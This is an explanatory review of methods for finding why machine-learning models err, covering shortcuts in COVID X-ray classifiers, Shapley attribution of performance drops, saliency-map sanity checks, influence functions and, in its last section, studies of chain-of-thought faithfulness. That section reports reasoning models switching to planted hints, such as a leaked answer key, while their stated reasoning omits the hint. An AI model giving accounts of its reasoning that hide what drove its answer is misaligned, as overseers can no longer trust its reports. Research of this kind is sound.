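Branwen accepts that networks can learn the wrong feature from biased data but thinks the story exaggerates the danger. Brightness is now an unlikely shortcut because developers routinely vary the brightness of training images at random. He argues that if the problem were so common and serious, people would have plenty of real examples of useless deployed systems and would not need this story. The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers of 2020 are a good real example of the flaw, though hardly any seem to have reached patients.

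### X-ray classifiers that recognised the source

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that several teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another. In such data, any consistent difference between the two sources, even the style of lettering, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek called this setup "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

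The researchers built similar classifiers from 408 positive X-rays, which others had collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The earlier teams had published instructions for making their models but not the trained models. The same instructions can produce a range of models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so the researchers trained and audited hundreds.

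DeGrave and colleagues also trained classifiers on X-rays from one region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from more similar sources. Both these classifiers and the earlier ones had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from the sources they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other dataset. They therefore lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

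A drop like this does not prove that a model uses shortcuts, and the researchers tested other explanations. Simpler networks did no better on outside images, so excess complexity probably did not cause the drop. The label might also have meant different things in the two sets. X-rays printed in publications probably showed visible signs of disease, whereas many of the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory and might have had clear lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

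To find specific shortcuts, the researchers used saliency maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to the output. The maps often highlighted the shoulders, the edges of the image, and the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. To test whether these features affected the output, the researchers edited the images, swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. On the negative image, the classifier's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. On the positive image, it fell only from 99.995 to 98.8 percent.

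For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their reported p-values imply that four of these swaps raised the negative image's score more than swapping the marker did, and that none lowered the positive image's score more. In another test, they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive X-rays. This raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120.

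These results are causal in the interventionist sense and are much better evidence than the maps alone. But they come from a few edited images. They show that a marker can have an enormous effect on the output, but not what share of the classifier's mistakes it explains.

Testing at outside hospitals can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, about as well on outside images as on familiar ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both sets of images, a classifier could improve its score on both by recognising men. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much each shortcut that still worked on outside images contributed.

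*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* later supported the general finding, concluding that such classifiers would probably do very badly on images from unfamiliar sources. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset before it is used for diagnosis. Researchers trained networks to detect particular shortcuts, then tested whether each network could separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset. Differences in sharpness and contrast were enough to do this in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can only find shortcuts that researchers have thought to test for.

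DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these classifiers was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Dividing up a drop in performance

When a model does worse in a new place, several things have usually changed at once. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for dividing the drop in performance among these changes. It treats each change as an intervention on one of the processes that produce the data.

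Suppose a model predicts that patients will spend one day in hospital for each point on a severity score. Apart from random variation, this is exactly right at hospital A, where the average score is 2. At hospital B each point means two days and the average score is 5, so the model's predictions are five days too short on average. The model would still be right if only the patients' scores had changed, and its predictions would be two days too short on average if only the relation between score and stay had changed.

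The contribution of each change depends on which one we imagine happening first, so the method averages over both orders:

Patients: ½ × [(0 − 0) + (5 − 2)] = 1.5 days

Relation: ½ × [(2 − 0) + (5 − 0)] = 3.5 days

This average is called the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. With more than two changes, it averages over every possible order, and the contributions always add up to the total. Sicker patients do no harm while the model's rule holds but make things worse once the rule fails. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally, which is a sensible convention but does not mean each change was responsible for half of it.

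Nobody can visit a hospital with B's patients and A's lengths of stay. The method estimates what would happen there by giving more weight to those of A's cases that resemble B's. It makes three assumptions:

- Someone knows which variables affect which, and the data include all of them.
- Each process can change independently of the others.
- Anything that happens at B also happened at least occasionally at A, because reweighting cannot supply cases that A never had.

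The first assumption is the hardest to meet, because data alone are generally not enough to determine which of two variables affects the other. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where the drop would be the same size in either direction, but the method should attribute it to a different variable in each.

The researchers tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from the American Midwest and tested it on 250 from the South. They had first removed many of the older Midwestern patients, so that they would know at least one cause of the drop in performance. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or about 30 percent, to the difference in age.

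They then trained a new model with more of the older Midwestern patients, and the rise shrank by 36.6 percent. This worked better than training on the Southern patients alone or on both groups together. The result is good evidence that age mattered, but age was the cause they had deliberately introduced. They left fixing the other causes, which accounted for most of the rise, to future work.

The method's answers can also be coarse. For a set of tumour classifiers trained and tested at different hospitals, it attributed most of the loss of accuracy to changes in the images, and little to changes in how their appearance relates to tumours. This helps a developer choose a type of repair, but it doesn't show whether the images changed because of a different scanner or a different stain. And because the method divides up an average over many patients, it cannot show whether the difference in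 age caused the wrong prediction for one patient.

### Doing without an explanation

The philosopher Alex London argues that careful testing can justify relying on a medical system that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it works. A false explanation also misled surgeons, who long preferred radical mastectomies because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. London thinks that choosing a less accurate model merely because people can understand it will lead to more deaths.

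He proposes that regulators approve a system for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would test it on data from varied places and compare it with existing care in trials, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

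London is mainly objecting to demands for a mechanism, and the interventionist definition doesn't require one. In a drug trial, researchers intervene by giving the drug to some patients and not to others. The trial can show that the drug causes recovery without showing how. Likewise, DeGrave and colleagues established that the side marker changed the output without having to trace its effect through the network.

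His argument is strongest when the task is stable, the inputs resemble the test inputs, and users mainly need to know the overall error rate. If the staff of a screening programme know that their classifier misses 5 percent of pneumonia cases, they can plan for those misses. A shortcut may do no harm in that setting as long as it keeps predicting the right answer.

The argument for relying on accurate predictions without a causal explanation is weaker when people start to act on the predictions. One neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used it to decide who could go home, those patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk. London argues that the hospital should use the network only for the task it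 was tested on, predicting deaths under usual care. That would prevent the mistake, but the hospital could not have discovered the danger from a test on past patients alone, because someone had to know why the death rate was low.

It is also hard to tell from test results how far a newly reported failure extends. If a classifier misses 5 percent of collapsed lungs in tests, a newly reported miss may be one of the expected errors, or it may be the first sign that the classifier misses half of the collapsed lungs on films from a new portable scanner. The hospital can measure the miss rate on that scanner without knowing why the classifier fails, but only if somebody suspects the scanner.

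The hospital must also decide which earlier patients to call back. If it knows that the classifier relies on chest drains, it can start by rechecking films that show no drain and that the classifier scored as clear. Without knowing the cause, it has to recheck every film scored as clear or accept an unknown number of missed cases.

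## Can attribution methods show why a model made an error?

When nobody knows what caused an error, an attribution method might suggest a possible cause. It scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, or each training example contributed to an output. Software usually displays pixel scores as a heat map. If the map of the kettle photograph highlighted the grass, it would suggest that the grass caused the error. From 2018 onwards, researchers tested whether such maps are reliable enough to support this kind of conclusion, and the results were mostly discouraging.

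### Gradient maps

A gradient map shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. If *S* is the score for a label and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the value of pixel *i*, the map shows

∂*S*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a model's "watering can" score rises until grass fills half of the picture, then levels off. In a photograph that is 80 percent grass, slightly more or less grass doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the whole lawn would correct the label.

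Integrated gradients, a later method, avoids this by starting from a baseline such as an all-black image, moving towards the real image in small steps, and adding up the gradients on the way:

(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*S*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* d*α*

Here *b* is the baseline and *α* runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). Two other variants recur in the tests. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network.

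### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides the image into patches, greys out random selections of them, and runs the model on each altered version. It then looks for a simple formula *g*, a weighted sum of the patches that remain, that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

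where *f*(*z*) is the model's score for version *z*, and *π*(*z*) gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original.

The kettle photograph can serve as a small worked example if we treat it as two patches, the lawn and the kettle, and substitute a kitchen counter when the lawn is removed. The investigator measured three of the four "watering can" scores earlier. We assume the fourth, for an empty counter, is 0.01.

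| | Lawn | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| With kettle | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Without kettle | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The lawn adds 0.61 to the score when the kettle is in the photograph and 0.54 when it is not. LIME averages the two, giving more weight to 0.61 because the versions with the kettle are closer to the original. If each change to the photograph halves the weight, the lawn gets ⅔ × 0.61 + ⅓ × 0.54, or about 0.59, and the kettle gets about 0.07.

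The Shapley value, which divided up the drop in performance between hospitals A and B, gives equal weight to the two orders in which the patches could appear:

Lawn: ½ × [(0.55 − 0.01) + (0.64 − 0.03)] = 0.575

Kettle: ½ × [(0.03 − 0.01) + (0.64 − 0.55)] = 0.055

These add up to 0.63, the difference between the model's outputs for the original photograph and the empty counter. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built a method called SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved that, within a broad class of explanations, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties.

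Both methods do well here because they use four real runs of the model, each of which is an intervention. With 20 patches there are over a million combinations, too many to run, so the software has to estimate. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), SHAP's approximations assume that features are independent and that the model is linear. Someone also has to choose what replaces a missing patch.

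### Maps of a network with random weights

A trained network's weights contain everything it has learned, so a saliency map that explains the network should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of several networks, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back.

The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized, while plain gradient maps changed. With integrated gradients, the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph in the map. The researchers point out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces similar images.

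In a second test, networks trained on shuffled labels memorised over 95 percent of them but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, and a casual viewer might well accept this as a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the images. A picture of one digit on a black background has little to highlight except the digit, so maps from a trained and a random network would look alike even if the method were sound. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from both guided backpropagation and plain gradients then highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network.

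This shows that a method can fail the test on some images and still depend on the model on others. Someone with one ordinary photograph cannot tell which case applies. Passing the test is weak evidence too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed when the weights did and took this to suggest that they highlight what the model really sees. But a map that depended on the weights in some arbitrary way would change just as much.

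### Planted faults

A stricter test is to build a model with a known fault and see whether the attribution maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network labeled the backgrounds alone with 97 percent accuracy. Most of the 15 attribution methods correctly put much of their weight on the background.

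The methods were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels and compared the attribution map for a mislabelled picture with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the two maps scored between 0.73 and 0.99, which made them too similar for anyone to identify a mislabelled picture from its map.

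In one study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. Three groups, each shown a different kind of map, gave median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 to a sound model, 2, 2 and 3 to one that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 to one trained on wrong labels. The testers rejected the last model more firmly, but mainly because they could see without the maps that the predicted breeds were wrong. People who know less about the subject, such as patients looking at X-rays, would have to rely on the maps more.

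### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in the bird and dog experiment, a developer checking a new model usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every training picture in one category. They counted a model as flawed if adding the same tag, pattern or blur to other pictures moved more than 85 percent of them into that category, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10 percent.

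When the flawed model relied on the tag in the picture, the maps highlighted it. On hand X-rays, maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag. But the maps of sound models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the flawed model and 0.76 for the sound one. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, which has no distinct object to highlight.

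The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested a list of the most influential training pictures and TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user chose in advance. The table gives the median ratings out of 5.

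| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because people did not clearly reject the flawed model. The ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations, since people who saw maps or TCAV scores rated the flawed model a point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions did not. But the flawed model's rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a hospital from installing it.

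Other papers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can help to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds do this. In an experiment from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), online workers had to spot a fault in how a dataset handled missing values. Those with SHAP scores consistently did better than those with LIME scores or only the model's predictions. They saw the scores for 1,000 cases plotted together on a graph, which may have made the pattern much easier to notice than if they had seen one explanation at a time.

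### When two methods disagree

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 had seen them disagree. One described a loan that a model had refused. The applicant's bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

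The study compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed most on the news articles. For most pairs of methods, under 10 percent of the 11 most important words appeared in the same position on both lists. This measure is demanding, since two lists with the same words in a different order could score zero. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP, which both score patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

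In a follow-up study, people familiar with attribution methods looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. LIME gave the lawn 0.59 and the Shapley value gave it 0.575 because they average the same measurements differently. Disagreement about whether bankruptcy helped or hurt an applicant is more serious, and an investigator can't resolve it from the explanations alone. The investigator could run the model again with the bankruptcy removed from the application. Even when methods agree, they may be wrong, because related methods can make the same mistake.

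### An impossibility theorem

Mathematical guarantees are not always a better basis for choosing a method than popularity. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed that two well-known guarantees do not help answer the very common question of what happens to the output if one feature changes a little.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. In a linear method, if the model simply adds together a separate function of each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem makes two assumptions:

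- The feature can take any value in a range around the present one, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the present input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. Taking the worst case over all the models in the family,

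specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

For example, suppose a model's only feature is the share of the picture that is grass, the baseline is no grass, and the photograph is 80 percent grass. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's score at 80 percent minus its score at zero, however the score varies in between.

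| Model | 0% grass | 50% | 80% | 90% | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rises steadily | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| B peaks and then falls | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C levels off | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A little more grass raises the score in model A, lowers it in B and makes no difference in C, but all three have the same attribution. A model could also behave exactly like A near 80 percent grass but score 0.70 with no grass, and its attribution would be zero even though the amount of grass affects its score. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because when a model adds up separate functions, any one of them can behave in these ways.

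The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions could predict the effect of small changes to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image tests changed one pixel at a time, and an investigator is more likely to ask about a larger region, such as a whole lawn or a whole tag. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for much simpler functions with correlated features, and finds that scoring features in groups avoids it.

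The 0.60 in the table is also how much the score would fall if all the grass disappeared. An attribution is easier to use safely when the investigator checks what the baseline was and whether that is the comparison they need.

### Horses and huskies

Attribution methods have found real shortcuts. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep network with a classifier that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. The deep network's heat maps centred on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's centred on the bottom left corner of certain pictures, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

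The researchers then tested the idea by cutting out the tag, which greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but barely affected the deep network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The paper takes its title from Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to answer arithmetic problems by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a commission of experts had apparently verified the performance, but the psychologist Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been reading the questioner's posture. Pfungst discovered this by changing one condition, and watching more correct answers would not have revealed it.

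Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups the heat maps for a whole dataset. It sorted the horse pictures into four groups, two of them based on the tag. It also revealed a flaw in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through the maps themselves. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that the software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. Changing how these strips were filled strongly affected the output.

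Nobody had suspected the tag or the strips, so these cases seem to contradict the 2022 experiments. The most likely explanation is that the program searched a large collection in which the shortcuts often appeared. By contrast, part of the 2022 study deliberately showed developers only pictures without the shortcut, where a map could not highlight it.

The best-known example of an attribution method exposing a shortcut is a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made it a bad classifier. They chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from one of the early layers of Inception, a Google image network. Adebayo and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, wrongly cite it as a case in which LIME showed that Inception itself relied on the background.

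"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced the attribution method LIME, reports a test of whether explanations help people notice a classifier's flaw. The classifier was deliberately trained on photos in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible feature before seeing the explanations, and 25 did afterward. LIME probably helped, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations.

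A less famous experiment in the same paper is better evidence because it used retraining to test whether the words LIME highlighted were reducing the classifier's accuracy. The classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, but it was only 57 percent accurate on web pages about the two subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. This word appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Online workers with no training in machine learning used LIME's explanations to choose words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, it was much more accurate on the web pages.

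### Which training examples were responsible?

None of these methods shows where the classifier learned its mistake. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) adapted from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how the model would change if one example had been missing from its training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain without the example, but doing this for every example would take far too long. If there are *n* training examples, the estimated change in the error on a test case *t* after removing example *z* is

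(1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*t*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the loss, which measures the error, and ∇*L* gives the change in an example's loss for a small change in each weight. *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves, or roughly how much the other examples limit changes in the weights. A negative result means the model would do better on the test case if trained without example *z*.

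An influence function estimates how removing a training example would change a model's prediction, but the estimate can be inaccurate when the dataset is small. Suppose a model with a single weight always predicts the average of its training values, which are 1, 2, 3 and 10. It predicts 4. Without the 10 it would predict 2, a change of −2, but the influence function gives (4 − 10)/4, or −1.5. The estimate is off because it treats the removal as a tiny change, and the 10 is a quarter of the data. With thousands of examples, it would be almost exact.

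Koh and Liang tested the method on an error they had caused deliberately. They used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Of the 24 children under ten, three had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the new model wrongly classified many children in the test data. They picked one of these mistakes at random and calculated the influence of every training example on it. The four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed this, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

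### How influence estimates fail in deep networks

That model was simple and met the formula's assumptions, which are that training has a single best solution and that the model has reached it. Deep networks generally break both assumptions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in a small image network with about 2,600 weights.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that this success often does not carry over to other networks. In a very small network trained to classify iris flowers, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates much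 worse. The quality of the estimates also varied with the test case, so a method that works for one wrong answer may fail for the next. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined such experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) because they thought the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

The retraining used as a check has its own problems. In both the iris experiments and Koh and Liang's image network, the researchers removed an example and continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again. This measures how the finished model would adjust, which may differ from how it would have turned out without the example. Basu and colleagues found that even retraining results could be noisy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

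These difficulties are probably worse for large language models. Removing one document among billions is likely to affect an answer less than changing the random seed would, so a convincing check would have to remove whole groups of documents and train several models with and without them. Developers could do this with less computation on a smaller model, but it might not make the same mistake. People outside the company usually have neither the weights nor the training data, so they cannot calculate the attribution estimates.

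### Testing what an attribution suggests

If the classifier that gave a collapsed lung a score of 0.12 relies on chest drains and the film shows none, a heat map of that film will highlight something else, perhaps a rib or the edge of the lung. That could easily mislead an investigator. When someone already suspects a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing maps of inputs that contain it, for the output it is supposed to favour. Here that means mapping films with drains for the collapsed-lung score.

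If the attribution map highlights the drains, the investigator has only a tentative hypothesis, because the maps of sound models also highlighted tags. The next step is to edit the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers on chest X-rays. Removing the drain from some images, adding one to others, and editing patches of the same size elsewhere for comparison would show whether the score depends on the drain. For a training example, the equivalent step is to retrain the model several times with and without it.

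These tests require a specific suspected cause, and searching without one takes many more runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking whether a model responds to small changes in just ten pixels, with no false alarms and a 90 percent chance of detecting a response, could take about 20,000 runs, even if the model's output is known to change smoothly. A heat map that narrows the search to a few objects can save most of that work, even if some of those objects turn out not to have contributed to the error.

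## Do a language model's stated reasons and internal activity show why it erred?

An investigator who suspects that chest drains misled an X-ray classifier can test the idea by editing the X-rays, but has to think of that cause first. Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can write out reasons for its answer, and these can suggest a cause. Anyone with a copy of the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes an input. Researchers have studied how far to trust each kind of evidence, mostly on small or artificial errors.

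### Hints planted in the question

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a reasoning model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Because they had added the hint themselves, they knew the probable cause of the switch without relying on the model's account.

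Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which later used much the same design on other models. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete. When reinforcement learning made models use the hints more, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

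Suppose a question about heart drugs comes with a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. The model switches its answer from B to C, which is wrong, and justifies C with three paragraphs about how the drugs work. Someone diagnosing the error from this text would look for a mistake in the pharmacology and might never learn that the note caused it.

### Twelve newer models

Young gave 498 questions to 12 models with public weights, the newest from early 2026, and added hints that each pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. Three others presented the option as part of an answer key, as what the grading software expected, or as an answer obtained through unauthorised access to the key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times with these five hints.

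Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. A second method accepted any chain of thought that contained telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and had three other models vote on the rest. The table gives the share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrases, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
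| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |
| All 12 models | 70% | 83% |

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate of 75 percent is nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young says the likely reasons are that the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement. Even within Young's study, the results depend on the judging method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other. For the professor hint, the two methods gave rates of 54 and 97 percent, probably because models often mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as their reason.

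Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key most often, in 79 percent of cases by Claude's judgement, and the supposed earlier conversation least often, in 36 percent. But the hint may not have influenced some of the answers that didn't acknowledge it. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model can change its answer for other reasons, including trivial changes to the prompt. If this happened on 9 percent of questions, and a third of the changes happened to match the hinted option, it would account for about 180 of the 650 switches in the 5,976 runs with the earlier-conversation hint.

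Many users see only the final answers, which left out much more than the chains of thought did. Relevant keywords appeared in about 88 percent of the chains of thought but only 29 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 percent of the chains of thought and 0 percent of the answers.

### Errors without a planted hint

Few real prompts contain a false answer key, but models also give misleading reasons for their answers to ordinary prompts. One sign of this is that a model answers yes to two contradictory questions, such as "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and argues for each answer differently. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard tests and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

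*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. On a measure of text similarity, the reasoning behind opposite answers was 96 percent as similar as the reasoning behind matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. These results suggest that reading a model's reasoning would often fail to reveal why its answer changed. They don't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant, because two arguments can share most of their words and still differ on the decisive point.

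A chain of thought is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. It also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If a model makes a mistake halfway through a long calculation and carries the wrong number to the end, that mistake probably caused the wrong answer. A few sentences defending a multiple-choice answer are much weaker evidence of why the model chose it.

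An investigator can test either kind of text by editing it and letting the model continue. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. According to Young, the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

### Copying activations from a working run

A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer passes a list of activations to the next. Within a layer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and a part called the MLP processes each token separately. Activation patching tests which of these activations matter to a failure:

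1. Find two similar inputs, one that fails and one that works.
2. Run the working input and save its activations.
3. Run the failing input, but at one layer and token, replace the activations with the saved ones. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the working one.
5. Repeat with other layers and tokens.

If the output is a score, the share of the gap that the patch closes is

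(patched score − failing score) / (working score − failing score)

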